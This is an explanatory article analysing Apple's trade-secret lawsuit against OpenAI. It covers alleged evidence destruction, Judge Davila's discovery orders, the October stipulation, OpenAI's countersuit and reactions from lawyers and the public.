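The Straits Times reported that Apple was accusing OpenAI of "actively destroying crucial evidence". But the line it quotes from Apple's lawyers, "evidence is being destroyed", doesn't identify who was destroying it. Apple gave details about two employees, and none of the quoted passages includes a claim that a manager or lawyer at OpenAI told them to wipe anything. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to requests for comment. Liu's September declaration covers device wiping and his AI experiments, and Apple's lawyers will be able to question him about it under oath.

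### What counts as destroying evidence?

Spoliation means destroying or losing evidence that someone had a duty to keep. The duty begins when a person can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. If Liu knew in June that Apple was investigating him, Apple can argue that he already had this duty.

Rule 37(e) of the federal civil rules applies only when electronic evidence is lost and can't be replaced. If Peng ignored Liu's advice, or if Apple can get the same files from another device, Davila can't impose a penalty under this rule. A jury might still hear about the advice, because it could suggest that Liu knew he had done something wrong.

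If evidence is gone because someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the loss hurts Apple's case, Davila can order measures to make up for the harm. For example, he might let Apple tell the jury about the loss. He could also instruct the jury to assume that the missing evidence was bad for the defendants, or even enter judgment against them, but only if he or the jury found that they had meant to deprive Apple of it. A message telling someone to wipe devices would be good evidence of Liu's intent, but Apple would need more to show that OpenAI shared that intent.

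Tan, by contrast, has sworn that he tried to remove Apple's information from his devices. Once someone expects a lawsuit, deleting a former employer's files can destroy evidence, even if he means to keep a promise to protect them, so it's safer to have an expert copy the device first. But Tan's alleged deletions in May 2025, more than a year before Apple sued, were probably too early to count as spoliation.

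### Did Liu give a secret file to an AI?

Apple's expert concluded that Liu used one of Apple's trade-secret files in March 2026. The defendants' expert reported finding no evidence that Liu had used a "purportedly trade secret file" with any AI platform. Both findings could be true.

The defence expert was responding to messages in which Liu said that his AI "agent", a program that carries out tasks by itself, had learned to run LTspice and review the results. According to 9to5Mac, the messages date from around the time of the alleged simulation. That doesn't prove the agent ever processed Apple's schematic, because Liu could have simulated Apple's circuit himself and taught the agent with a different one. LTspice isn't an AI platform, so the expert's finding, as Bot Mutiny reports it, leaves open Apple's more basic claim that Liu used the schematic in his work for OpenAI.

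The finding also depends on which devices the expert examined. At the end of August, Apple was still asking for the Mac mini on which Liu allegedly ran the simulation. The traces Apple has seen reached the MacBook through iCloud, which copies files and messages but doesn't normally copy system logs. The Mac mini may therefore hold much better evidence of what the agent did.

Apple argues that giving a trade secret to an AI that learns from it may lead to "irreversible and continually propagating uses". Whether that could have happened here depends on what Liu meant by "learned". An agent usually reads a file into temporary working memory, which doesn't change the underlying model. It may also save notes for next time, but someone can find and delete those. The secret would be much harder to remove if a company later used the conversation to train a model. If Liu's agent ran on one of OpenAI's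 models, OpenAI should be able to check whether it used the conversation for training.

Apple also said that Liu used a tool at OpenAI with the same name as one of Apple's internal engineering applications. The shared name alone is weak evidence, because he might have copied Apple's program, rebuilt it from memory or just reused the name. If the tool is on one of his devices, an expert could compare its code with Apple's.

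The defendants had the MacBook for weeks, and Apple complained that they had chosen not to inspect it before putting forward theories "that the device's data disproves". In October, Davila declined to decide which expert was right about deletion. The dispute will probably continue until both sides have examined the same devices.

### What Davila ordered on 13 October

In a federal lawsuit, the two sides usually can't demand evidence from each other until they have met to plan discovery, and each then has 30 days to answer a request. In August, Apple asked to start early. It wanted written answers within 30 days and a deposition of OpenAI (sworn answers to lawyers' questions) within 50, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple renews push for expedited discovery in OpenAI trade secret misappropriation lawsuit*. World IP Review's *Apple presses court to probe OpenAI’s mystery hardware* reports that Apple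 also argued its secrets could be impossible to recover once OpenAI had built them into products.

A judge can allow early discovery for "good cause". Courts in Davila's district generally follow *Semitool v. Tokyo Electron America* (2002), which weighs the need for speed against the burden on the other side. Davila gave Apple part of what it wanted:

| Apple's request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Forensic images the defendants had already collected | Granted |
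| Documents used to guide or conduct interviews with Apple candidates | Granted |
| All LINE chats between Liu and Peng since 1 January 2026 | Granted |
| Depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| Deposition of a fourth person | Refused for now |
| Deposition of OpenAI and io Products as companies | Granted, including on the roles of Tan, Liu, Peng and a person whose name is redacted |
| All research documents on metal finishes, power management or battery functionality for consumer hardware | Refused at this stage |
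| Anything involving "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred until Apple defines the term better |

The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five for material they had already collected for the lawsuit.

Davila called Apple's concern about losing logs and metadata "well-taken" and noted that courts have treated the risk of destruction as a reason to allow early discovery. He didn't need to find that anyone had destroyed evidence. He also said that Apple's requests were still "quite broad" after Apple had narrowed them, and that complying would be "onerous". He called the defendants' complaint that Apple wanted to "rummage through" a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous", but thought they were ignoring the preliminary list of trade secrets that Apple had already given them.

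The order applies to OpenAI's consumer hardware group, including its robotics team, and covers technical presentations that summarize the job interviews or refer to Apple technology or parts. These documents may help Apple, which has so far said very little about what candidates revealed. If interviewers wrote down details of an unreleased Apple product, Apple could finally show that a candidate revealed a secret in an interview. If the summaries discuss only candidates' skills, OpenAI's claim that these were ordinary interviews becomes much stronger.

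The LINE chats could show whether Liu moved his conversations with Peng there to hide them from Apple. They start three weeks before he left the company, so they should also cover some of the period when he was allegedly coaching her. Apple might not be able to get them any other way, because LINE encrypts chats by default so that only the participants can read them. If Liu and Peng had both deleted a conversation, the app's operator probably couldn't supply it.

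The early depositions have a drawback for Apple. Each side can normally take ten depositions, of up to seven hours each, and needs permission to question the same person twice. Davila declined to exempt the early depositions from these limits. Apple may therefore have to question Tan before it has seen all of OpenAI's documents, and it might not be allowed to question Tan again.

### What Apple has to wait for

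Davila's refusal to make OpenAI hand over the research files matters most for Apple's claims about suppliers, such as the partner that allegedly used Apple's metal-finishing process for OpenAI. The files might show where the finish came from. They would also show Apple's lawyers a great deal of OpenAI's work on unreleased products, most of which may have nothing to do with Apple.

He said requests like this were better suited to ordinary discovery, so Apple can ask again. Apple would have a better chance with a narrower request, such as one for OpenAI's orders and messages to the particular partner. It could also demand documents from the partner, though that would be harder if the partner is abroad.

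Davila called the term "Apple Originated Information" "amorphous as currently defined". A vague term makes it hard to search OpenAI's files. A drawing with an Apple confidentiality label would be easy to recognize, but an engineer might not be sure whether her notes draw on something she learned at Apple ten years ago. Davila gave Apple five days to discuss the term with the defendants and propose a more precise one.

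About two weeks later, the judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Some of these details may have been covered by the requests he had deferred. The device information could help Apple identify other computers to ask for. OpenAI had already promised to make forensic images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026).

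Under the first order, Apple had to question Liu, Tan and Peng within 30 days of receiving all the responses. If the defendants met their 27 October deadline and the schedule didn't change, all three would have testified by 26 November. Apple filed its new allegations about Tan's copied MacBook on 30 November. The filing's detailed account of his searches, deletions and external drive looks like what an expert would find in a forensic image, though Apple may have learned some of it by questioning him.

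Each company can demand evidence from the other in discovery. Axios points out that this could force two very secretive companies to reveal how they recruit people, develop hardware and protect confidential information. OpenAI can ask, for example, for Apple's records of the storage bug and of how often former employees kept their access. Judges commonly let only outside lawyers and experts see the most sensitive documents, so engineers at either company are unlikely to see the other's designs. Apple's lawyers can still use what they find to make new claims.

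## Has the court barred OpenAI from using Apple's information?

Yes, through an agreement that Judge Davila approved on 16 October 2026 and can enforce. In it, all the defendants promised not to access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information while the case continues. Davila never ruled on Apple's request for a preliminary injunction. He hasn't found that OpenAI used any of Apple's information, and OpenAI didn't admit to using any by signing the agreement.

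### What Apple asked for

After suing in July, Apple told OpenAI in writing that it would seek a preliminary injunction unless OpenAI met five demands, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*. Apple says OpenAI accepted three of them: to stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information, to halt any ongoing use or disclosure, and to preserve evidence. The companies couldn't agree on the other two, which were that Apple be allowed to inspect devices, cloud storage, email and workplace chat programs such as Slack, and that OpenAI search its own systems for Apple's information.

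By the time Apple filed its motion on 3 August, the main disagreement was about the inspection. Apple still asked Davila to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that the ban would also cover soliciting that information. Apple also wanted to recover any of its information that OpenAI still held.

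OpenAI replied that an order was "completely unnecessary" because it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets. But a judge could hold OpenAI in contempt and fine it for breaking an order. Apple would first have to persuade a judge to issue one if OpenAI had only broken a promise in a letter.

### The four-part test

A preliminary injunction can hurt a defendant who later wins at trial, so a judge needs more than a serious accusation to grant one. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

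1. It is likely to win the case.
2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favors it.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit applies the test a little more flexibly. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), a plaintiff that raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get a preliminary injunction if the hardships tip sharply in its favor, it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and the injunction is in the public interest.

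To show it was likely to win, Apple relied on the records of Liu's downloads and, from the end of August, on the schematic he allegedly used at OpenAI. This evidence was strong against Liu but weaker against OpenAI. Axios reports that OpenAI responded to the injunction request on 31 August. The company could rely on its arguments that Apple had protected its files badly and hadn't identified any secret.

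Irreparable harm is harm that money can't repair later. Apple told the court that every day without an injunction let OpenAI "embed their knowledge of Apple's stolen information" in its hardware work. It also warned of its secrets being "used and spread throughout OpenAI", The Next Web reports. If an engineer based a power circuit on a stolen schematic, her colleagues might then choose a battery to fit the circuit and a case to fit the battery. A year later, nobody on the team could unlearn the schematic, and it may be very hard to tell which of their decisions depended on it.

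OpenAI's best reply was probably that Apple had waited almost six months after its February letter to ask for an injunction. In *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985), the Ninth Circuit treated a long delay as a sign that the harm wasn't urgent. Apple could answer that some of the conduct came after the letter, since Liu allegedly last opened Apple's storage on 27 April.

In a recent trademark case in the same district, iyO, which makes ear-worn devices, won a preliminary injunction against OpenAI over the name "io". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also applied to io, Sam Altman and Jony Ive, and came ten months after a temporary restraining order. But injunctions are easier to get in trademark cases, because since 2020 federal law has presumed irreparable harm once the trademark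 owner shows that it is likely to win. The Defend Trade Secrets Act contains no such presumption.

OpenAI's own denials helped Apple on the balance of hardships, because a company with no use for Apple's secrets loses little if a judge orders it not to use them. The inspection carried more risk for OpenAI, because it could expose a great deal of its unreleased work to an expert hired by a competitor.

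The public interest supported arguments on both sides, since Congress has chosen to protect trade secrets and California protects people's freedom to change jobs. A ban on using particular information doesn't stop anyone from taking a job, but a vague ban might make former Apple engineers afraid to use ordinary skills.

### The hearing on 14 October

Davila heard the injunction request in San Jose on 14 October, about two weeks later than first planned. Claims Journal reports that he said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information. Bot Mutiny reports that he had also scheduled a hearing on early discovery for that day, but canceled it and decided the motion based on the written filings.

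He was more doubtful about the inspection. Apple had proposed examining every device and repository that contained its trade secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, answered that Apple would limit the inspection to a small number of people, because OpenAI had "a few bad apples" and knew who they were.

That made the request much easier to grant. It is also in some tension with Apple's August claim of "misappropriation at the organizational level", although a few people could implicate the whole company if one of them runs its hardware division.

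OpenAI then volunteered not to use the disputed information. It also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices that might hold Apple's confidential data, according to MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Apple had accused at least 13 people, including Liu and Tan, of keeping or using its information, so the 14 employees may be mostly the same people.

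Davila's "highly likely" was a prediction, and he could have changed his mind. Granting the injunction wouldn't have settled who was right. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that a judge's findings at this stage aren't binding at trial, because the parties often have to argue from incomplete evidence.

### What the order of 16 October covers

Apple and all the defendants put the undertaking into a stipulation, an agreement between the parties to a lawsuit that they can ask the judge to approve. They signed it on 15 October, and Davila approved it the next day. The table compares Apple's five original demands with the stipulation's terms as The Dispute Index summarizes them.

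| Apple's demand | OpenAI's answer before the motion | Terms of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop accessing or using Apple's confidential information | Accepted | Included |
| Halt any ongoing use or disclosure | Accepted | Included |
| Preserve all evidence | Accepted | Included, as a promise not to destroy relevant evidence |
| Allow forensic inspection of devices, cloud storage, email and chat | No agreement | Included for employees' devices and accounts that hold Apple's information |
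| Search OpenAI's systems for Apple's information | No agreement | Not listed |

The defendants had 14 days to submit the images to Apple's expert. This duty was separate from the one in Davila's discovery order of 13 October, which covered images they had already made.

Apple therefore got a limited inspection, and Judge Davila can now enforce OpenAI's earlier promises. He declared the injunction motion moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, so he never applied the four-part test.

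The listed terms don't mention acquiring or soliciting Apple's information, though Apple had asked the court to ban both. The omission could matter when an OpenAI interviewer asks an Apple engineer about an unreleased product. The interviewer is arguably trying to access confidential information, but an express ban on soliciting it would have left less room for argument. The terms also don't mention returning Apple's files. Leaving the files in place for now makes sense, because moving or erasing them could destroy evidence.

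### Did the judge order OpenAI to "stop"?

According to Inquisitr, an Apple spokesperson told CBS News on 27 November that OpenAI "has already been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information". There is an order, but "stop" implies that OpenAI was using the information, and Davila made no such finding. The spokesperson also didn't mention that OpenAI had agreed to the terms. Inquisitr's article repeats 9to5Mac's statement that Apple "has requested" a preliminary injunction, but that request had been moot for six weeks.

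OpenAI did not admit to having Apple's trade secrets when it agreed not to use them. A company can make that promise and still deny that it ever took them. Some coverage nonetheless treated the agreement as a confession. The headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) goes on to describe them as secrets "it seemingly admits it has".

AppleInsider's reading has some basis, since imaging 14 people's devices would make little sense if nobody thought they held any of Apple's files. But any such files could be the unwanted leftovers that OpenAI described in August, and a forgotten file doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI used it.

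OpenAI also had good reasons to agree even if it had done nothing wrong. It had apparently accepted most of these terms before Apple filed the motion. By agreeing, it avoided a written finding that Apple was likely to win, which would have been unwelcome as it prepares to go public with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. It also got a much smaller inspection than Apple had first proposed.

Apple benefited too. OpenAI could have appealed an injunction immediately, and an appeals court might have narrowed it or found the evidence too thin.

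Apple may have trouble using the agreement at trial to show that OpenAI is liable. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a party from using a compromise to prove that a disputed claim is valid. The two sides could argue about whether the rule covers a temporary agreement like this one, but even if it doesn't, a promise not to use something is weak evidence of past use.

### What it means for people building the devices

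Before the agreement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *Apple's trade secret claims could disrupt OpenAI's hardware plans* that a broad injunction could restrict OpenAI's use of particular manufacturing processes, suppliers, or work by former Apple employees. The agreement is much narrower, according to The Dispute Index's summary. It doesn't ban any product or supplier by name or remove anyone from a job, so OpenAI can keep developing its speaker.

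In the simplest case, an engineer finds an old Apple presentation in her iCloud account. She shouldn't open it, because that would count as accessing it, or delete it, because it may be evidence. The safest course is to tell a company lawyer, who can have an expert copy the account and then block her access to the file.

It's harder to stop using the information if it has already gone into a design. Suppose OpenAI's speaker contains a power circuit that an engineer based on an Apple schematic. Even if OpenAI locked the schematic away, it would still be using Apple's design every time it built a prototype. The company might have to have engineers who had never seen the schematic design a new circuit from a list of requirements, such as voltage and size. This could take months, and the new circuit might also need a different circuit board.

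The same problem arises with the manufacturing costs that Apple says Tan put into slides about the defendants' devices. If OpenAI set its own cost targets from those figures, removing the slides would leave Apple's information in the targets. OpenAI would need to recalculate the targets from new supplier quotes. If a supplier was using Apple's metal-finishing process, OpenAI would have to stop ordering that finish and either choose another or develop one independently.

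Information that people remember is the hardest to control. If an engineer saw a battery design fail at Apple, OpenAI could keep her out of deciding whether to use it, but would then lose some of the experience it hired her for. It might also be hard to know when to do this, because the five groups of secrets in Apple's complaint cover most of the work of making a device.

Apple would face a similar difficulty if it accused OpenAI of breaking the agreement. A log of someone opening an Apple file after 16 October would be fairly clear evidence. A remark in a design meeting would be much harder to prove, and Davila would have to decide whether it revealed an Apple secret or just reflected what an experienced engineer knows.

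## What does OpenAI accuse Apple of in its countersuit?

OpenAI accuses Apple of getting its hardware plans from a man who had recently worked at OpenAI, much as Apple accuses OpenAI of doing. It also says Apple threatened suppliers that work for both companies and set a "trap" that lets it accuse almost any departing employee of theft. Apple denies using the man to get OpenAI's secrets or trying to suppress competition. The claim about him could be serious for Apple if OpenAI proves that Apple asked him for confidential plans. The trap argument is weaker, because it might explain how people ended up with Apple's files but not why they would use them.

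### The man who went back to Apple

OpenAI first told Judge Davila about the man, who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned, on 14 October. Hours later, at a hearing, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI said the man had sent "over a hundred highly confidential files" about at least one unreleased device to personal accounts and had presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. The files included images of hardware, engineering and manufacturing data, and information about suppliers, according to Claims Journal. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked at that point for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims.

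OpenAI said on 27 November that the man spent six months at the company and left in June 2026, so he must have joined around the same time as Liu. He allegedly sent "dozens of OpenAI documents" about a prototype to his personal phone numbers, then gave his presentation in July "at Apple's request", Gulf News reports. OpenAI had mentioned a hundred files in October, but the prototype documents may be only some of them.

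OpenAI also suggests that "stealing those documents may have been his reason for joining OpenAI", The Straits Times reports. This is a guess, since people leave jobs after six months for many reasons. As with the supplier information Tan allegedly emailed himself, what he did with the documents later matters more than why he joined.

The claim that Apple requested the presentation is therefore the most important part of OpenAI's account. Without it, the account describes only Apple rehiring someone who had kept some files. But OpenAI still has to show what Apple asked for. A manager might have wanted to hear how OpenAI organizes its teams, and the employee might have volunteered its product plans. Apple also sued OpenAI that month, so it may have wanted to know whether OpenAI was using Apple's secrets. If Apple's lawyers arranged the talk for that purpose, Apple could try to keep some of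 it confidential as a legal communication. Apple hasn't publicly offered either explanation. The invitation, the slides and the attendance list would answer many of these questions.

Apple said in October that it had investigated and found no confidential OpenAI information, and that its policies prohibit using information from former employers. It asked OpenAI for more specifics and said it would work with OpenAI to investigate, according to Inquisitr. A search of Apple's systems could easily miss documents on the man's personal phone and couldn't detect information he had shared only in conversation.

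Apple calls the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own lawsuit. OpenAI's timing in October gives that claim some support, but it doesn't show that its accusation against Apple is false.

### The counterclaims

OpenAI makes 12 counterclaims in an 81-page filing, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) lists three legal grounds: federal trade-secret theft, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law. It doesn't mention an antitrust claim, which would probably require OpenAI to prove Apple's power in a particular market.

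News reports on the day of the filing didn't say what remedies OpenAI wants. The table shows what the law generally allows for its main accusations. The legal grounds marked "probably" are inferred from the facts OpenAI alleges.

| Accusation | Legal ground | Main facts alleged | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple took secrets through the rehired employee | Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) | He copied documents about a prototype and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff | Injunction, damages, and up to twice the damages again if Apple acted willfully and maliciously |
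| Apple threatened suppliers | Probably interference with contracts and unfair competition | Suppliers moved OpenAI's work to a night shift or dropped it | Damages, including punitive damages in serious cases, and an injunction |
| Apple restricts recruiting by former employees | Probably unfair competition | Those who joined OpenAI may not try to poach former colleagues for a year | An order not to enforce the restriction |
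| Apple traps people who leave | Probably unfair competition | Apple mixes work with personal accounts and later accuses people of theft | An order to change its practices |

California's unfair competition law wouldn't bring OpenAI much money. A private company can use it to get an injunction or to recover money or property the other side wrongly took, but not to get damages. OpenAI must also show that it lost money or property.

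The restriction on recruiting may be the easiest for OpenAI to challenge. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), a California appeals court struck down a similar restriction under section 16600, the state's ban on non-competes. The employees in that case were recruiters, so the restriction stopped them from doing their jobs. But a federal judge in Davila's district applied the ruling more widely in *Barker v. Insight Global* (2019). Apple could cite *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), which upheld a restriction of this kind.

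A win for OpenAI on this point would do little to weaken Apple's lawsuit, because Apple is suing Liu over a laptop and files, not for recruiting Peng. Recruiting Peng may have broken Liu's contract, if his contract contained the restriction.

Under the usual deadline, Apple has until 18 December to answer the counterclaims or ask Davila to dismiss them. If Davila accepts Apple's amended complaint, OpenAI will probably have to refile the counterclaims with its new answer.

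### Did Apple threaten suppliers?

OpenAI says Apple demanded that suppliers identify their OpenAI projects and the employees assigned to them. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, Apple also wanted the names, locations and responsibilities of employees with previous Apple experience. Apple then allegedly tried to keep people associated with OpenAI off future assignments. That would give suppliers a good reason to keep their best engineers off OpenAI's work, since they might not be able to move them back to Apple's.

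OpenAI alleges that some suppliers feared losing Apple's business and rescheduled meetings with OpenAI so that Apple wouldn't see them. It says a finishing company moved OpenAI's production to a night shift, which raised costs, and another supplier dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple". OpenAI doesn't name any of these companies, and the published quotations don't include an actual threat. A supplier that depends on Apple might avoid being seen with OpenAI even if Apple had never mentioned it.

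A large customer can usually take its business elsewhere, and can warn a supplier that it might. To prove interference with a contract, OpenAI must show that Apple knew about the contract and intentionally disrupted it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Bear Stearns* (1990), California's supreme court said disruption could include making a contract more expensive or burdensome to perform. The night shift might therefore count as disruption even if the supplier delivered everything OpenAI ordered.

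OpenAI may find it harder to sue over the dropped work. If the supplier had planned the work but hadn't signed a contract, OpenAI would have to show that Apple did something wrongful apart from the interference itself, such as breaking another law. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the same court applied that rule to contracts that either side can end at any time.

Apple may also have had a legitimate reason for some of its alleged questions. It says a partner used Apple's metal-finishing process for OpenAI, so it might ask who knows that process and whether they now work on OpenAI's parts. If the partner is the company that moved to a night shift, Apple could say it was enforcing its contract. Protecting the process wouldn't explain a demand to know about every supplier's OpenAI projects, or pressure to drop work that had nothing to do with Apple's secrets.

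The suppliers' emails could be the best evidence. Suppliers may be reluctant to testify against a company whose orders they depend on, especially Apple.

### How is the "trap" supposed to work?

OpenAI's argument has four steps:

1. Apple encourages employees to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts, so company files collect there.
2. When they leave, Apple prevents an orderly separation of their work and personal accounts, so they still have some of the files.
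3. Apple continues to access their devices and accounts, which lets it "monitor and ensnare" people who go to competitors.
4. Apple accuses them, and their new employers, of stealing the files.

OpenAI says this method lets Apple "accuse virtually any departing employee, and their new employer", according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Faisal reports that OpenAI compares leaving Apple to the Eagles song "Hotel California", in which guests can check out but never leave.

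OpenAI's claim about personal accounts has some support, since Apple staff do keep work files in iCloud under their own accounts. But the messages OpenAI published show a colleague helping Liu separate his files, not Apple preventing him from doing so. OpenAI would need evidence from other former Apple employees. It has about 400 on staff, so it should be able to find such evidence if the practice is common.

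It isn't clear what OpenAI means by continued access, which may only be access to messages that still reach a returned laptop. Using control of iCloud to open former employees' accounts would be much more serious, but OpenAI doesn't accuse Apple of that in any of the published quotations. OpenAI may also have trouble suing over Liu's messages, because generally only the person whose privacy was invaded can sue.

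OpenAI's hardest claim to prove is that Apple designed all this as a trap. Apple would have had to deliberately leave its secrets in the private accounts of people leaving for competitors, which would weaken its own claim that it protected those secrets. Carelessness seems a simpler explanation. Proving carelessness would still help OpenAI defend itself, but would do much less to show that Apple competed unfairly.

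OpenAI says Apple can use these accusations to slow a competitor. The lawsuit has already delayed OpenAI's hardware program, according to TNW's *OpenAI tells the court Apple's trade-secret case is "a mess of Apple's own making"*. But the law generally protects the right to sue, even when a lawsuit hurts a competitor. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), an antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit loses this protection only if it is objectively baseless and the plaintiff is using the legal process itself to hurt a competitor. Courts have applied similar protection to other kinds of claims. OpenAI would struggle to call Apple's suit baseless after Davila said he would probably grant an injunction.

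Apple replies that its case is about deliberate theft and use, "not about inadvertent retention of Apple information". This is a good answer to the trap argument if Apple can prove its allegations, because Apple's practices might explain why Tan still had its cost figures, but not why he allegedly put them into slides about OpenAI's own devices.

### Could the countersuit hurt OpenAI's defense?

Apple accuses OpenAI of misconduct "at an institutional level", in a passage JURIST quotes. In August, OpenAI described the same events as "the benign, lawful conduct of former employees", according to Claims Journal (2026). In its countersuit, OpenAI has to connect one former employee's conduct to Apple, and Apple can respond with the same argument OpenAI made in August.

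Files on the rehired man's phone don't by themselves show that Apple used them, just as Apple files on Liu's laptop don't show that OpenAI used them. OpenAI tries to tie Apple to the alleged misuse through the executives who attended the presentation. But if hearing about secret plans is enough to make Apple responsible, OpenAI will find it harder to distance itself from what Tan knew and allegedly passed on. Apple's effort to hold OpenAI responsible for its hardware chief likewise makes it harder for Apple to avoid responsibility for its own executives.

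OpenAI says its plans reached senior people at Apple, but news reports on the countersuit don't describe any Apple product or decision that changed as a result. Apple has alleged more than OpenAI about actual use of the information it says was taken, citing Liu's circuit simulation and Tan's slides.

OpenAI also asked Apple candidates for slides about their past work and called this ordinary interviewing. Apple could describe the July presentation as an ordinary conversation with a returning employee. Whether either description is accurate depends on what the person was asked to reveal and what they showed.

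Both companies may also want to change their positions on how much detail a trade-secret claim needs. MacRumors (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI said Apple had never properly identified its secrets, while Apple said such disputes should wait until after discovery. OpenAI can point to documents about a particular prototype, but it will still have to explain which information in them is secret. Apple would contradict its earlier argument if it demanded those details immediately.

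OpenAI's criticism of Apple's security could also hurt its own case. OpenAI faults Apple for leaving Liu's access open, but by its own account, an employee sent more than a hundred confidential files out of OpenAI. It told the court about the files four months after he left. OpenAI must now show that it took reasonable steps to protect them, and if a jury excuses OpenAI's lapse, it may excuse Apple's as well.

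Both companies could also claim similar harm. Apple warned in August that its secrets could "get embedded in [OpenAI's] products and operations" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could answer that Apple's executives can't forget OpenAI's hardware roadmap. They might change the timing or price of an Apple device without copying any part of OpenAI's, which would be very hard to trace. The October agreement restrains only the defendants, so OpenAI would need a separate agreement or order to stop Apple from using its information. Some of that information will lose its protection when OpenAI's first device goes on sale, which may happen before the trial.

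Proving that Apple stole secrets wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it had done the same. A jury could find both companies liable and award damages to each. Davila could also hold a separate trial on some of the counterclaims, especially those about suppliers, which involve different witnesses from most of Apple's case.

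## How did lawyers, investors and the public react?

The outside lawyers who commented in July generally took Apple's case seriously, though Mark Lemley of Stanford thought some of the conduct Apple complains about was legal. Online, people joked about the messages Apple quoted, and some had little sympathy for either company. OpenAI has since cut a funding round and put off its share offering, but news reports attribute the cut to weak investor interest, and OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay before Apple sued. It had also delayed the launch of its first device before the lawsuit.

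### What outside lawyers said

Lemley told Reuters on the day Apple sued that the complaint "has the potential to be a very big case", even though OpenAI was free to hire hundreds of Apple's staff. In Stanford Law School's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope*, he adds that "coaching" Apple employees on how to leave isn't illegal in California either, and "may actually be part of good business practice". If he is right, OpenAI's advice about exit interviews and the "dreaded walk out" can't by itself make the company liable. Apple could still use the advice as evidence of concealment if it proves that the recruits who received the advice took files.

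According to Inc.'s *Apple Made 1 Small Mistake in Its Massive Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he also thought it was embarrassing that Apple's lawyer had thanked the wrong man for a phone call, but that the error was unlikely to affect the case much, partly because letters between lawyers "won't be admissible in court". But if a judge excluded the February letter, Apple would lose its simplest proof that it had warned OpenAI.

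Two lawyers who spoke to the trade magazine IAM sounded more impressed by Apple's case (Biermann (2026), *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene*). Matthew Kohel, a partner at Saul Ewing, pointed to the amount of evidence Apple described. He expected Apple to use Liu's "LOL" message to show malice, which it needs to do to get exemplary damages. But he also faulted Apple for failing to recover Liu's laptop and leaving its storage open to him for weeks. AppleInsider, drawing on an interview with an attorney, doubted that pointing to these lapses would help OpenAI much (*It's not our fault if you can't keep trade secrets*, 2026).

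Patricia Dyck, a partner at Cybernetic Meadow Law, compared the case to *Waymo v. Uber*, the 2017 dispute over self-driving cars, and called it "as troubling, if not more". She noted that Apple's complaint rarely uses "upon information and belief", and took this as a sign that Apple has solid evidence. It's a weak sign, because Apple also states its thinly supported metal-finishing claim as fact.

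Both lawyers expected OpenAI to distance itself from its employees. Kohel thought it would call Liu a "rogue actor", and Dyck said its best chance was to "throw their employees under the bus" and claim it hadn't known. So far OpenAI has defended them. Its August post said Tan was widely known as "one of the most innovative leaders" at Apple, and the defendants later argued that Liu had downloaded files for Apple's benefit. OpenAI could still disown Liu if the evidence against him holds up, but it would be much harder to disown Tan, who runs its hardware division.

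Dyck also considered laches, a defense against a plaintiff who waits unreasonably long to sue and harms the defendant by waiting. OpenAI might argue that Apple knew about Tan's early conduct but waited to sue while OpenAI spent two years building a hardware business. Dyck called this "a very weak" argument, and it looks even weaker now. The DTSA gives an owner three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the theft. Apple sued less than three years after January 2024, when Tan allegedly copied his MacBook, so its suit was on time even if it knew about the copying immediately.

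Biermann warned that the case could last for years, because the median trade-secret case takes more than three years to reach trial. Judge Davila has since scheduled the trial for barely a year after Apple filed, although an appeal could make the case last much longer.

### Jokes and suspicion online

*Apple v. OpenAI Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, a roundup from July, pairs 42 quotations from the complaint with two reactions each, mostly from technology writers, investors and users of the forum Hacker News. Many of the reactions seem to have been chosen because they were funny, so they can't show what the public thought.

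People joked about Liu's "LOL", and one Hacker News user answered it with a line from the television series *The Wire* about taking notes on a criminal conspiracy. The journalist Alex Heath said the filing had "some cringe details". Many of the people joking assumed that Apple's account was true.

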